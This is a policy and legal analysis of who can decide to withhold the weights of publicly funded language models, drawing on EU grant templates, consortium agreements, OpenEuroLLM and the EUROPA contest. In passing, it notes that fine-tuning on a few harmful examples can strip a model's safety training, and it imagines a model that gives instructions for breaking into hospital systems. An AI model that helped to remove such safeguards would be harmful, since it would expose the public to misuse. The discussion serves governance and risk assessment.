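# Who can decide to withhold the weights of state-funded language models

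## What it means to withhold weights, and who has a say in a public project

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Everything it learns in training is stored in its weights, a list of numbers that can be hundreds of billions long. Anyone who has the weights and a large enough computer can run, examine and alter the model without the developer's help or permission.

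Governments that fund language models usually plan to publish the weights, because a ministry that wants good software in the national language gains little by keeping them private. But late in the project, a tester may find that the model gives dangerous instructions, or a newspaper may discover its archive in the training data. Somebody may then want to stop the release, and it is not always clear who has the authority to do so.

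### Why publication is final

Developers can share a model without handing over its weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a scale that runs from models nobody outside the developer can use, through chat applications and APIs (which let other people's programs send requests to the model), to weights that anyone can download. The developer keeps the files and can cut users off at every stage before the last, but cannot recall weights once they are released. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a page, which deters casual users, but a determined person will find a copy that someone stored or uploaded elsewhere. The developer also cannot fix a flaw for everyone, because each user decides whether to install the corrected version.

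Training on a small number of harmful examples is enough to undo a model's safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests, according to Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, from the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI. They also point out that a developer can release withheld weights at any time but can never take them back, which is a reason to hesitate. But where a model is not capable enough to be dangerous, the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and one of those benefits is adapting models to neglected languages. For a modest national model, a dispute over data or ownership may be a more likely reason to withhold the weights than danger.

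Withholding means not publishing weights that exist, and it comes in several forms:

- Refusal. The holder keeps the weights for good. It may still let people use the model through an API, and it can change its mind.
- Delay. The holder publishes later, ideally once it has met some stated condition. Z.AI did this with its model GLM-5.3 in 2026. By the account of Tse and colleagues, it first let vetted security partners test the model, then widened access, and published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. A delay with no condition and no date is hard to tell from a refusal.
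- Controlled access. Only applicants who are approved or who sign a licence get the files. The Dutch model GPT-NL is available on such terms, and the developers of Sweden's GPT-SW3 released it in stages. The control is only as good as the recipients' discipline, since each of them now has a copy.
- Withdrawal. The developer removes weights it has already published. This is the weakest form. After the company Runway took down its page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, a user put the model back online as an archive: ZXC172, in *Stable Diffusion v1.5*.

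Whether people who already have the files may keep using them after they are taken down depends on the licence. Stable Diffusion came with an irrevocable copyright licence. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) observe in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that Meta's licence for its Llama models is explicitly revocable. Revoking a licence makes further use unlawful but does not remove existing copies.

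### The parties and their contracts

Tan and colleagues list four ways states go about building models: a government hires private laboratories; universities and civic groups build a model together; the state closely controls a company; or a public body provides the service itself, as with GPT-SW3. The choice affects who ends up holding the weights. A public body that trains its own model has the files, while a government that hires a laboratory may have only its contract to rely on.

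In a typical project, a ministry sets the aim and the budget. A funding agency chooses which applicants to fund, signs the contract and pays in instalments. A computing centre grants hours on a supercomputer. A university or research institute employs the people who train the model, often with partners from other universities or companies. Data suppliers such as publishers, broadcasters and libraries provide text, sometimes on terms that limit what may be done with a model trained on it. The regulator is not a party to these contracts and enforces law that binds developers whether or not public money is involved.

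Real projects mix these roles. Hugging Face, a company, led the BigScience project, which produced the multilingual model BLOOM. The French National Centre for Scientific Research supported the work, and the team trained the model on a French public supercomputer. In such a project, "the state" means several organisations, each with its own documents.

Two of those papers matter most. The first, the grant agreement, is the contract between the public funder and the organisations it pays. The European Commission's *Model Grant Agreement for the Call for Proposals 2022CE160AT013* covers youth projects in the EU's outermost regions, not AI, but its first page shows the usual layout. The European Union, represented by the Commission as "granting authority", is on one side. The coordinator, which deals with the funder on behalf of the group, is on the other, along with the other beneficiaries,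 who join by signing a form. A national ministry is not a party unless it is itself a beneficiary, so it may care a great deal about the model and still have no rights under the contract.

The consortium agreement is the contract among the organisations that share the grant, and it covers matters such as ownership, voting and publication. Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, requires one, but Ideal-ist's *Consortium Agreement Models* explains that the agreement is private and that the Commission does not endorse any of the model texts in circulation. One such text is DESCA, whose version 2.0 appears on a Commission help page as the IP Helpdesk's *Model Consortium Agreement* (2025). Partners can adapt a template, so the clause that decides whether one partner can block a publication may differ from project to project, and outsiders cannot count on being able to read it.

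The coordinator passes on reports and money, but whether it can overrule a partner depends on what the partners agreed. The licensor, the legal entity that grants users the right to use the weights, may be the coordinator, another partner, or several partners jointly.

### Right, leverage and control

It is not enough to ask who is "in charge". Suppose a ministry wants a model of the national language. Its research agency signs a grant agreement with a university, and a national computing centre provides the machine time. The agreement lets the agency forbid publication only on grounds of national security. An engineer at the university holds the password to the project's Hugging Face page.

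A week before the release, a newspaper complains that its articles are in the training data, and the minister wants to wait. The agency has no right to forbid the release, because a copyright complaint is not a matter of national security, so it holds back the last instalment of the grant, which leaves the university short of money. The computing centre, eager to please, cancels the university's remaining hours. But the training is over and the weights are on the university's disks, so the engineer still publishes them on Friday as planned.

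This case involves three kinds of power. A legal right to forbid release comes from a contract, licence or statute, and is limited by its wording. Leverage is the ability to penalise release through the loss of money, computing time or somebody's job. Practical control belongs to whoever has the files and the account used to upload them. The agency's legal right did not cover this complaint, and its leverage came too late. If the complaint had concerned national security, the agency could have gone to court, but unless the court acted before Friday, the agency would have won a claim against the university without getting the weights back.

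Leverage over the weights shrinks as a project goes on. Before training, a computing centre can prevent the weights from being created by refusing the computing hours. Afterwards it has little to refuse, unless the only copy is on its own storage, in which case it has practical control, perhaps without realizing it. An employer's leverage lasts longer. The university could have ordered the engineer not to upload the weights, and most engineers would have obeyed. Each new copy also gives its holder control. If five partners hold the weights, any one of them can publish, so withholding requires all five to agree.

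Something similar happened among private companies with Stable Diffusion 1.5. Runway uploaded the weights, and Stability AI, which had donated the computing time for training, asked Hugging Face to take them down as a leak of its intellectual property. In *Legal issue(s)*, a Hugging Face employee, julien-c, publicly flagged the page, wrote that Hugging Face did not know what agreements, if any, existed between the two firms, and asked both to explain themselves. Runway's chief executive replied that there had been no breach and thanked Stability AI for the donation. Stability AI's lawyers then reversed the request. They gave no reason in the public thread, so it does not settle who was legally right. It does show that Stability AI could not stop the upload despite having supplied the computing time, and then had to turn to Hugging Face, the only other party that could remove the page.

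### Four questions for any project

Because the three powers can sit with different organisations, a project's papers have to answer four separate questions.

1. Who owns the weights? Grant contracts speak of a project's "results", and trained weights are among them. Paying for results does not by itself make the funder their owner.
2. Who is obliged to publish them? A promise at a press conference is not the same as a clause in a grant agreement. Where such a clause exists, a developer that withholds the weights may be in breach, and it will need an exception in the text or the funder's consent.
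3. Who may object, and on what grounds? Funders, partners, data suppliers and regulators may each have a ground of their own, such as security, a commercial interest, copyright or a statutory duty. An objection on the wrong ground can fail even when the worry behind it is sound.
4. Who carries out the release? Somebody has the files and the password, and takes instructions from somebody else.

On the third question, the EU's AI Act imposes duties on how providers handle a model, but these do not amount to a general requirement to ask permission before publishing weights. The most demanding duties apply to general-purpose models classed as posing systemic risk, and the Act presumes that a model belongs in this class once the computing used to train it passes a threshold. According to Tse and colleagues' summary of the rules, providers of these models, including openly licensed ones, must evaluate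 them, test them against attack, report serious incidents and keep them secure.

### What a written procedure would contain

An organisation can have the power to stop a release without having a procedure for deciding whether to stop it. A formal withholding procedure is a written rule that names who decides, what triggers a review, which criteria apply and how the decision is recorded. A statement of good intentions does not meet this definition. Meta's chief executive once said that the company would not open-source a model if its abilities changed in kind and releasing it felt irresponsible. Kembery and Reed (2024) noted at the time, in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedures for Model Access Decisions*, that Meta had not explained how it would make such a decision.

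Company policies have since supplied some of the missing parts. According to the table in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Meta's policy now rules out releasing models in its "high" risk tier, and Nvidia's requires an independent committee to approve the risk assessment of its highest-scoring models. Both entries give a criterion, but only Nvidia's gives a decision-maker. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls for release decisions to rest on concrete, testable safety criteria, and for release to be delayed when a model fails them. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones, with full release in the green, restricted or staged release in the yellow and suspension in the red. They say less about who should decide, mainly mentioning other people's proposals that developers set up governance committees.

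*The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models*, by Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, proposed a review board in May 2022, the fullest early sketch of a decision-making body. A foundation model is a large model that others adapt to many uses. The four researchers, writing for a Stanford research centre, objected to each developer setting its release policy alone. They divided the decision into what to release, to whom, when and how, and wanted access to widen only under certain conditions, such as a waiting period and a safety standard.

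The board would review requests for access case by case. A developer announces which models are available for study, and a researcher submits a short proposal stating the aim, the kind of access needed and a plan for the risks. At least three board members, including the developer, review the proposal, and the board recommends approval, rejection or deferral. The developer then makes the final decision and, if it approves, provides the requested access. The developer may go against the board's recommendation, but the wider community would see that it had.

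By the definition above, the proposal does well on who decides and how the decision becomes known. Its criteria are the scientific merit and importance of the research and the soundness of the plan for its risks. Its weak point is that review begins only when a developer invites access requests from outside researchers, so a developer that uploads its weights for everyone avoids review. The developer also makes the final decision, so the board can only embarrass a developer that ignores its advice. Embarrassment might matter more to a public university than to a company, but this seems untested, and no developer or funder is known to have adopted the proposal. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, has announced an advisory board for the same centre's Foundation Model Transparency Index, but that board advises on the index and does not review releases.

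Two and a half years later, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, widened the subject from research access to all kinds of access. They define governing access as deciding which groups get which kind of access to which parts of a model, and under what circumstances. A government evaluator might receive the weights while the public gets a chat window. They want companies to publish their criteria for granting access, revoking it and not releasing a model at all. They also found that no major law at the time explicitly distinguished between kinds of access.

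Under the more detailed proposal in Kembery and Reed's earlier paper, a company would test what a model can do under each kind of access, assess the skills and resources of each group of users, and commit in advance to the conditions for granting or revoking access. It would name the people accountable for the decision. For each major release, it would write a report on the evaluations, the risks and benefits, and the circumstances that would change its mind. These steps cover the criteria, the decision-maker and the record, and a rule that no new kind of access opens without a safety case would serve as the trigger. Kembery and Reed urge particular caution about releasing weights for download, because a company can revoke access to an API but not to downloaded weights.

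Both papers address companies that own their models and run their own servers. They discuss governments as evaluators, regulators and users, but hardly at all as funders of the training. A public project's rule would also have to specify things a single company can take for granted, starting with which of several organisations it binds. Kembery and colleagues list as an open problem how laboratories can make a decision to withhold "robust and enforceable". In a consortium, part of the answer is a rule that settles who keeps the files and the password while the other members are still deciding.

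## OpenEuroLLM: what an EU grant and a consortium contract allow

OpenEuroLLM is a European project to build a family of openly licensed language models covering all the official languages of the EU. Twenty organisations share the work, so no single laboratory can decide alone whether to release the weights. What each organisation may do depends mainly on the grant agreement with the European Commission and the consortium agreement among the partners. Neither contract seems to be public, but templates for such contracts are, and they give a fair idea of how much power the funder and a dissenting partner are likely to have.

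### Twenty partners and several funders

The partners are research institutions, companies and supercomputing centres. Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague coordinates them and Peter Sarlin of the Finnish company AMD Silo AI is co-leader, according to *OpenEuroLLM*, the project page of ÚFAL, the university's linguistics institute. The Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform's *OpenEuroLLM* lists an unusual participant, the Alliance for Language Technologies (ALT-EDIC). An EDIC (European digital infrastructure consortium) is a legal body that several EU member states set up together, so ALT-EDIC answers to governments.

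OpenEuroLLM's budget is €37.4 million, of which €20.6 million, or about 55%, comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for putting digital technology into use. This type of grant covers half of a participant's costs, or three quarters if the participant is a small or medium-sized company. Charles University (2025) named industry and national funders, including the Czech education ministry, as sources for the rest. The ministry has its own contract with the university, which appears in a Czech database of research projects as TA ČR's *Open European Family of Large Language Models*. That contract could contain conditions on the models, but the database names only Charles University as a main participant. Any conditions would therefore give the ministry leverage over the university, which coordinates the project, but not over the other nineteen partners.

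The grant runs for 36 months. The Commission planned to sign it in February 2025, and the consortium had held its opening meeting by early March. In December 2026 the project is therefore about three fifths of the way through, and it should end in early 2028. In mid-2026 the project's website, *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe*, presented goals, partners and events but no finished family of models, so the main decisions about release have probably not been made yet.

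### What the call requires

The first terms of the grant are in the European Commission's call for proposals, *Cloud, data and artificial intelligence* (2024). Its FINETUNE topic offered up to €25 million for an open-source foundation model that smaller European companies could adapt to their own uses. The winning consortium must scale up an existing European model and release it under an open licence. It must provide the weights and also components that developers of "open" models often withhold, such as anonymised training data.

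Because of security concerns, however, the next sentence of the call provides for a European entity to license the model and its components "to European actors meeting the necessary conditions". The licensor must be established in the EU and must not be controlled by any country outside it.

These two requirements are hard to reconcile, because an open licence normally gives everyone the same rights, wherever they live, while a licence for Europeans who meet certain conditions is controlled access. Perhaps the drafters only wanted a trustworthy European licensor, so that European companies could be sure of getting the model. Or perhaps they wanted to keep the weights from outsiders, in which case the consortium would have a duty to withhold them from an American or Chinese company. The call does not list the "necessary conditions" or name anyone to judge whether an applicant meets them.

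The duty to publish has to come from Article 11 of the standard contract for these grants, the European Commission's *Digital Europe Programme (DIGITAL) General Model Grant Agreement* (2023). Under that article, beneficiaries must carry out the project described in the contract's first annex and comply with the call. A more direct clause obliges beneficiaries to put their results on the internet under open-source licences, but it applies only where a call imposes "continuity or interoperability" obligations, and in the FINETUNE call the answer to that item is "No".

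Annex 5, which holds the special rules on intellectual property and publication, contains a more general duty. Beneficiaries must disseminate their results "as soon as feasible", subject to restrictions due to intellectual property, security rules or legitimate interests. A partner that wanted to withhold the weights would naturally cite these exceptions, and "legitimate interests" is broad. It could add that under Article 37, Annex 5 prevails over the project description, where a promise to publish would normally appear. The template does not settle whether these arguments would succeed. The Commission's best answer would be that the two documents do not conflict, because the exceptions limit only the general duty and this consortium also accepted a specific one.

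Asking for an amendment would be safer for the consortium. The coordinator sends a request with reasons, and the Commission has 45 days to answer. Silence counts as a refusal. The two sides cannot agree to a change that would call the original award into question. A six-month delay for further testing would probably be allowed, but cancelling the release probably would not, since the Commission awarded the money to make an open-source model available.

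### What the Commission can forbid

The model grant agreement lists every option the Commission might use, and only the signed version is binding, so the signed terms may differ. Most clauses in the model agreement give the Commission no right to stop a release.

The Commission cannot withhold the weights as their owner, because Article 16 of the grant agreement leaves the results, including the weights, with the beneficiaries. Under Annex 5, results belong to whichever beneficiary generated them, unless the consortium agreement provides otherwise. The Commission receives only rights of use. It may use non-sensitive results for information, dissemination and publicity, which includes placing them in open databases. If it had the files, it might argue that this right allows it to publish the weights over a partner's objection, though that would stretch a clause that seems to have been written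 for reports and photographs. In a public emergency, it can also require the owners to license results to third parties who need them to respond.

Article 17 requires beneficiaries to inform the Commission before any publicity or dissemination likely to have a major media impact, which the launch of a European language model may well have. They need not wait for an answer, and because the article sets no minimum notice, an email on the morning of the upload might be enough.

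The security clauses are stronger. Nobody may disclose EU classified information to outsiders without the Commission's explicit written approval, so the Commission could forbid the release of the weights if they were classified. That seems unlikely for a model meant for wide use under the call. A second clause covers sensitive information with a "security recommendation", which could include unclassified weights. If the recommendation restricts disclosure, beneficiaries again need written approval. However, the call lists these recommendations as additions to the grant agreement, alongside checks the Commission makes before signing. To add one after signing, the Commission would probably need to amend the agreement, which requires the consortium's consent.

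Ethics rules could lead to a similar requirement. Every proposal under the call goes through an ethics review, which for AI projects covers human oversight, fairness, transparency and social impact. The reviewers' demands can become part of the contract. If the contract required an ethics committee's approval before release, uploading the weights without it would be a breach. It is not public whether OpenEuroLLM has such a condition.

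The clause most likely to matter applies where a call restricts participation for security reasons, as FINETUNE does. Beneficiaries then need the Commission's prior approval to license their results to third parties established in, or controlled from, ineligible countries. The eligible countries are the members of the EU and the European Economic Area, plus any other associated country that passes a security assessment. None had passed when the call came out, so a licence to a university in Zurich or Manchester would have needed approval, as would one to the European subsidiary of an American company.

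Anyone in the world can accept an open licence, so the clause, read literally, would require OpenEuroLLM to get approval before publishing its weights under one. The request would have to describe the planned use in detail and assess the likely effect on EU security. Nobody can do this for an unknown number of anonymous downloaders, which suggests that the drafters were thinking of a deal with a particular foreign company.

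On the wording alone, the better reading is that the restriction covers all licences, including open ones. The contract refers only to "licences". In the equivalent rules for Horizon Europe, the drafters wrote "exclusive" where they meant to limit a clause to exclusive licences, and left the word out of the security restriction. There is some support for a narrower reading that would exclude open licences. An annex to the call summarises the restriction as one on "exclusive licensing", and it would be odd for the Commission to pay for an open release and then require special permission for it. A careful coordinator would still ask for approval in writing, unless the signed agreement or the European Commission's *Annotated Grant Agreement* (2024), the official user guide, makes an exception for open licences.

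If the broad reading is right, the Commission can forbid a worldwide release of these weights. But the clause is a poor tool for dealing with a dangerous model, because it depends on who receives the weights. A harmful model could go to every company in the EU without approval, but a worldwide release of even a harmless model would need approval because someone in Australia, for example, could download it.

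A related rule requires the beneficiaries to make sure that no ineligible country, and no entity from one, can control or restrict the results. If the partners had built their model on Llama, they would have needed the Commission's agreement, because Meta, an American company, can revoke Llama's licence and so could have restricted the results.

### What the Commission can only punish

If a partner breaches one of these prohibitions or any other term of the contract, the Commission has several remedies, nearly all of them financial.

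| Measure | When the Commission may use it | Procedure | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection of costs (Article 27) | A cost was ineligible | The beneficiary has 30 days to comment | The Commission does not pay that cost |
| Grant reduction (Article 28) | Serious breach, including of the call conditions | The beneficiary has 30 days to comment | The beneficiary loses a share of its grant in proportion to the breach |
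| Suspension of the payment deadline (Article 29) | A report is missing, or there are doubts about the amount due | Immediate | The money arrives later |
| Suspension of payments (Article 30) | Serious breach, proven or suspected | Warning letter, then 30 days for a reply | Payments to the beneficiary stop for a time |
| Suspension of the grant (Article 31) | Serious breach, proven or suspected | Warning letter, then 30 days for a reply | Work done in the meantime earns no funding |
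| Termination (Article 32) | Serious breach, or a change that undermines the award | Warning letter, then 30 days for a reply | Funding ends, but duties on security, intellectual property and dissemination continue |

None of these measures is an order to keep the weights private. Even suspending the whole grant does not obviously stop an upload, because the stated consequences are financial and uploading a finished model costs almost nothing. The 30-day reply periods also make the strongest measures slow, so a partner could publish the weights after receiving the warning letter but before the measure takes effect.

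The Commission normally pays about 80% of a grant at the start, which here would be some €16.5 million, so at this stage it would mostly be threatening to take money back. A beneficiary that causes damage deliberately or through gross negligence must also compensate the Commission, and EU law allows the Commission to exclude offenders from future grants. For a university that depends on European research money, exclusion could be far worse than losing a single payment.

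The same measures apply to a partner that withholds the weights without a good reason. Failing to comply with the call conditions is a listed example of a serious breach, so the partner risks its grant. The Commission could also take a dispute over either improper release or refusal to publish to the EU's General Court. A judge might in principle stop an upload in time, but the Commission would first have to learn of it and find a clause that forbids it. The Commission's powers as a regulator under the AI Act do not depend on the grant.

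### How a partner can object

A partner may have a better chance than the funder of stopping a release. Under *Specific Rules*, Horizon Europe's version of Annex 5 to the grant contract with the Commission, a beneficiary must tell the others before it disseminates results, and they can object. The partners can change the notice and objection periods, and many do so through the DESCA template. The annotated edition, DESCA (2024), allows more time but limits how long an objection can delay dissemination.

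OpenEuroLLM has a Digital Europe grant, and Annex 5 for that programme contains no such procedure. Any right to notice has to come from the consortium agreement. The model agreement lets the partners add such a right, as long as it does not contradict the grant.

| | Horizon Europe Annex 5 | DESCA | Digital Europe Annex 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to partners | 15 days | 45 days | None |
| Time to object | 15 days after receiving notice | 30 days after receiving notice | No procedure |
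| Admissible grounds | Significant harm to the objector's legitimate interests in relation to results or background | The same kind of harm, an adverse effect on the protection of its results or background, or disclosure of its confidential information | None listed for partners |
| Length of the block | Until the partners take steps to safeguard those interests | Up to 90 days from the objection, provided the partners have addressed it | Not applicable |

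"Background" means what a partner brought to the project, such as an existing dataset or piece of software. "Protection" refers mainly to intellectual property, such as the chance to file a patent before publication rules one out. These rules cover the public disclosure of results in general, which seems to include putting weights on a public website, even though they were designed around journal articles and conference talks.

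Under DESCA, an objector must write to the coordinator and to the partner that plans to publish, with a precise request for changes. The partners then discuss how to meet the objection, and the objector may not unreasonably keep objecting once they have taken suitable measures. If nobody objects in time, publication may go ahead. The coordinator receives the objection but has no casting vote. The procedure applies until one year after the project ends.

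The 90-day limit is open to dispute, because publication after 90 days is allowed "provided that the objections of the objecting Party have been addressed". An objector could argue that its complaint is still unanswered and the block continues. The publishing partner could reply that a maximum delay would have no effect if the objector could extend it by staying dissatisfied. The Horizon Europe rules set no maximum, so an objection with a valid ground can block publication for longer, although the objecting partner has less time to raise it.

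DESCA also contains a stronger right, unrelated to the 90 days. No partner may publish another partner's unpublished results or background without that partner's written approval. The owner needs no special ground to refuse and faces no deadline. According to the template's commentary, each beneficiary alone decides on the first publication of its own material.

It is unknown whether OpenEuroLLM uses DESCA. The IP Helpdesk describes the template as suited to Horizon Europe grants, and some of its cross-references point to provisions that the Digital Europe grant agreement lacks. For example, DESCA's clause on objections relies partly on a procedure that is in the Horizon Europe grant agreement but not in the Digital Europe one. Lawyers could easily fix this, but if they left the template unrevised, the partners could end up disputing how to fill the gap.

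### The same upload, two objections

Suppose the partners had signed DESCA's terms with suitable corrections. On Monday 11 January 2027, a university tells the others that it will upload a new model on Thursday 25 February, exactly 45 days later. They have until 10 February to object. (Under the Horizon Europe default, the university could have waited until 10 February to give notice at all.)

One partner, a company, has contributed a private collection of expert questions and answers that it also sells. The university used the collection in the last stage of training. On 1 February the company objects that competitors could use the published weights to get much of what its customers pay for. It asks the university to release only the weights from before that stage.

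This objection fits the text well because the collection is the company's background, the company has a legitimate interest in selling it, and the requested change is precise. The company would still have to show significant harm, which might be difficult if the collection made up a tiny part of the training data. The university can simply upload the earlier version on 25 February as planned and negotiate about the rest. If it insists on publishing everything, the company can delay the upload until 2 May. An objection on the last permitted day, 10 February, would have extended the delay to 11 May.

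If the company had carried out the last stage of training itself, it would not need to prove harm. The finished weights would be its own results, and the university could not publish them without the company's written approval.

In a variant of this hypothetical case, the dates are the same but the objector is a research institute in the consortium. It has tested the model and found that it gives usable instructions for breaking into hospital computer systems. On 1 February the institute objects on the ground that criminals will misuse the weights.

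This may be the more important objection, but it fits the clause badly. Publication would not endanger the institute's patents or other protection, and it would not reveal the institute's confidential information unless the university planned to publish a test report marked confidential. The remaining ground is harm to the institute's legitimate interests in relation to its own results or background, but the people at risk are hospital patients, whom the clause does not mention.

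The institute's lawyers would have to argue that releasing the weights would harm the institute itself, not just the public. They could say that the institute helped to build the model, that its name will be on it, and that a hospital attack would damage its reputation or expose it to claims. An arbitrator might accept this, especially if part of the model was the institute's own work. If the institute had only run the tests, it could be the partner best placed to discover the danger, but its argument would be much weaker, because its results would be test scores and releasing the weights would not harm those.

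The requirement to ask for precise changes causes another problem. The institute could ask for more safety training, and the university could provide it well before May, but anyone who downloads the weights can cheaply remove such training. It is unclear whether the objection would then be "addressed", though the university would probably say that it did what the institute asked. If the institute thinks nobody should publish this model, DESCA has no obvious place for that objection, since the procedure is about how and when to publish.

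The institute has other options. If the release contains the institute's own unpublished work, it can refuse written approval without discussing hospitals. It can also alert the Commission, and should probably do so anyway, because beneficiaries must report events likely to affect or delay the project. It can also try to persuade the other partners to vote for a delay. Persuasion might work best in practice, because few universities would want to publish despite a written warning of this kind.

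### When several partners own the weights

The example assumed that one partner owned the model, but in a project like OpenEuroLLM, one group may prepare the data while another designs the training run and a third operates the supercomputer. Under the Horizon Europe rules, partners jointly own a result if they generated it together and their contributions cannot be separated. A set of weights fits that description fairly well. The Digital Europe template has no such rule and leaves the partners to agree on ownership among themselves.

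DESCA gives joint owners two options. Under the more restrictive one, each owner may license the result to outsiders after giving the others 45 days' notice and fair compensation, but may not let those outsiders sublicense it. These terms suit a private deal better than a free release. Apache 2.0, a common licence for open models, expressly allows sublicensing, so a single owner could have trouble releasing the result under it without the others' consent. Under the other option, each owner may exploit the result and grant non-exclusive licences without asking or paying the others.

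The choice between these paragraphs could matter more than the objection procedure. Under the first, one of five joint owners might block an open licence by declining to cooperate. Under the second, one owner could release the model while the other four were still discussing whether it was safe, although they could still use the objection procedure if they acted in time.

### Who decides inside OpenEuroLLM

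The signed contracts would settle many of these questions. They might yet appear in the Czech state register, where public bodies, including public universities, must publish many of their contracts. The register holds comparable agreements from other projects, such as the European Commission's *Grant Agreement* for GoE, a project coordinated by a Rotterdam medical centre, and the *Commercial Grade Items Acceptation Methodology Consortium Agreement* (2026), which follows the DESCA template. No agreement for OpenEuroLLM is easy to find there, but this does not prove that none exists or that the partners lack a procedure for withholding weights.

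Little is public about the project's governing bodies either. Its website lists the partners but no board or committee with authority over releases. If the partners followed DESCA, they would have a General Assembly, in which every partner is represented, and probably a smaller executive board. The coordinator would carry out these bodies' decisions and could withhold payments from a partner that the General Assembly had found in breach. The model grant agreement does not give the coordinator the task of approving releases.

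The clearest public statement about release is in an OpenEuroLLM presentation that Hajič prepared for a meeting in Poznań, where a slide on evaluation ends with "Models released based on evaluation results". That could mean that the partners will withhold a model that fails a safety test, or that they won't publish one that performs badly in a language such as Estonian. The rest of the slide suggests the second meaning, since it covers benchmarks in each language and keeping test questions out of the training data. However, the project's website includes safety evaluation among its goals, and the call lists validation of the model's safety as one measure of success, so a partner that wanted to delay the release of an untested model could cite both.

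At most, the slide provides a trigger and the beginning of a criterion. It names no decision-maker, sets no passing score and mentions no record. That falls well short of a formal withholding procedure, although one line on a slide may summarize something longer.

ALT-EDIC could have more influence than its place in the list of partners suggests. The call mentions a future EDIC as a possible licensor for the model, and names the programme that supports the Alliance for Language Technologies as one of the channels for distributing it. AMD Silo AI could hardly be the licensor, because its parent company is American. If ALT-EDIC became the licensor, the governments behind it would gain a say over the licence that the grant agreement does not give them. Their freedom to refuse or restrict access would depend on ALT-EDIC's statutes and on the rights that the owners of the weights gave it. They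 would also have to act before another partner uploaded its own copy.

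## EUROPA: a company-led model whose sponsor is also its regulator

One company, Domyn of Milan, leads EUROPA and is in charge of what may become one of Europe's largest open models. In OpenEuroLLM, decisions are spread among twenty partners. The European Commission chose EUROPA in a contest, helps provide its computing time and will enforce the AI Act against it. The Act also covers OpenEuroLLM, but EUROPA is the more interesting test because its model could be large enough to fall under the strictest rules. The Commission might then have to consider stopping the release of a model it sponsored.

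### A prize of computing time

The Commission launched the Frontier AI Grand Challenge on 13 February 2026 with EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body. The fullest public account of the terms is *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026), from the Italian supercomputing centre Cineca. The winner had to train a model with at least 400 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. The model had to comply with the AI Act and open science principles, including open weights and architecture. Only organisations established in the EU and under EU control could apply, and they needed experience with models of more than 100 billion parameters. Universities could join a bid, but a private company had to lead it.

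The prize was up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total computing capacity for one year. EuroHPC, a joint legal entity of the EU and participating countries, has bought 12 supercomputers, according to EuroHPC JU (2026). The public terms mention no cash.

On 19 June the Commission announced that Domyn's consortium had won. The consortium also includes two institutes of Fraunhofer, the German research organisation. Domyn's chief executive, Uljan Sharka, promised a "fully open-source" and reproducible model within a year, which companies and governments could run on their own machines at no cost (Marchandon, *Italy's Domyn to launch open source frontier AI model within a year*, Reuters). By late October the plan was for a model with about 500 billion parameters, to be released in 2027 (葉, 2026, *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘*).

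### What binds the winner

The public statements all describe an open model, but they differ on how firmly Domyn has promised one. Cineca lists open weights among the benchmarks the model "must meet". In its launch notice, *Turning strategy into action* (2026), the European Commission uses the softer phrase "expected to deliver open models". According to *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge*, from DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology firms, applicants had to commit to "broad community access". A free API might satisfy that commitment without any release of weights. In the award notice, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026), the Commission promises that the model will be "openly available" but names no licence, release date or penalty.

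These announcements are not contracts, so the binding terms are more likely to be in the Guide for Applicants, which Cineca told applicants to read, and in whatever agreement Domyn signed after winning. The Guide is hard to find now that the contest is over, and the agreement does not seem to be public. The contest required open weights, so the terms probably do too, but outsiders cannot tell when Domyn must publish the weights, whether it may delay for safety testing, or what happens if it never publishes them.

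Because the prize is computing time, EuroHPC could presumably cut off a winner that broke the rules, but only until training ends. After that, the sponsors would have to rely on a legal claim, if the contract gives them one, or on Domyn's wish to use EuroHPC again.

Domyn has some commercial reasons to withhold the weights. It sells proprietary models to banks, governments and heavy industry, and a free model with 500 billion parameters could compete with its own Domyn Large, which has 263 billion according to heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model*. It also has creditors, having raised about $1.1 billion in August 2026, roughly 90% of it debt, to expand its Colosseum supercomputer (Stanciuc, 2026, *Milan’s Domyn raises over $1bn Europe’s largest AI round, mostly in debt*). But a popular free model could bring paying customers to Colosseum, and breaking its public promise would embarrass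 a company that sells to governments.

Domyn's training-data agreements with governments could also limit what it can publish, because a ministry that supplies records might insist on restrictions. Sharka expected the first of these agreements within weeks of the award. Domyn's backers include G42 of Abu Dhabi. The Commission presumably satisfied itself that Domyn was under EU control when it won, but a later sale could put the weights under different management. Baker (2026) argues in *Europe and Open Source AI* that publicly funded assets need safeguards to keep them serving the public after an acquisition or restructuring. Whether EUROPA has such safeguards depends on its contract, which is unpublished.

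### Two contests with looser terms

The requirement for open weights was a change of policy. EuroHPC and the EU-funded project AI-BOOST had already run a smaller contest, the Large AI Grand Challenge, which opened in November 2023. Four start-ups shared €1 million and 8 million hours of computing on two supercomputers, according to LUMI, the Finnish centre that hosts one of them. Models had to have at least 30 billion parameters.

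The Commission's launch text, which IEU Monitoring reproduced, expected winners either to publish their findings or to release their models under an open-source licence limited to non-commercial use. A winner could therefore meet the Commission's expectations with a research paper and keep its weights permanently, without seeking an exception, making a safety argument or getting anyone's consent. Tilde, a Latvian company and one of the winners, nevertheless published the weights of its 30-billion-parameter model in 2025.

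A larger German contest also seems to leave the choice to the developers. SPRIND, the federal agency for breakthrough innovation, is spending €125 million on its Next Frontier AI Challenge. Ten teams start with up to €3 million each, and the three that reach the last stage can receive up to €26.5 million each by autumn 2028. SPRIND takes no shares in return and says the teams stay in control. It wants them to become large companies and will help the three finalists try to raise up to €1 billion each. Its public descriptions of the contest include no duty to publish weights. The participation agreement could still contain one, though that would be surprising for a programme meant to attract private investors.

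### Will EUROPA cross the AI Act's threshold?

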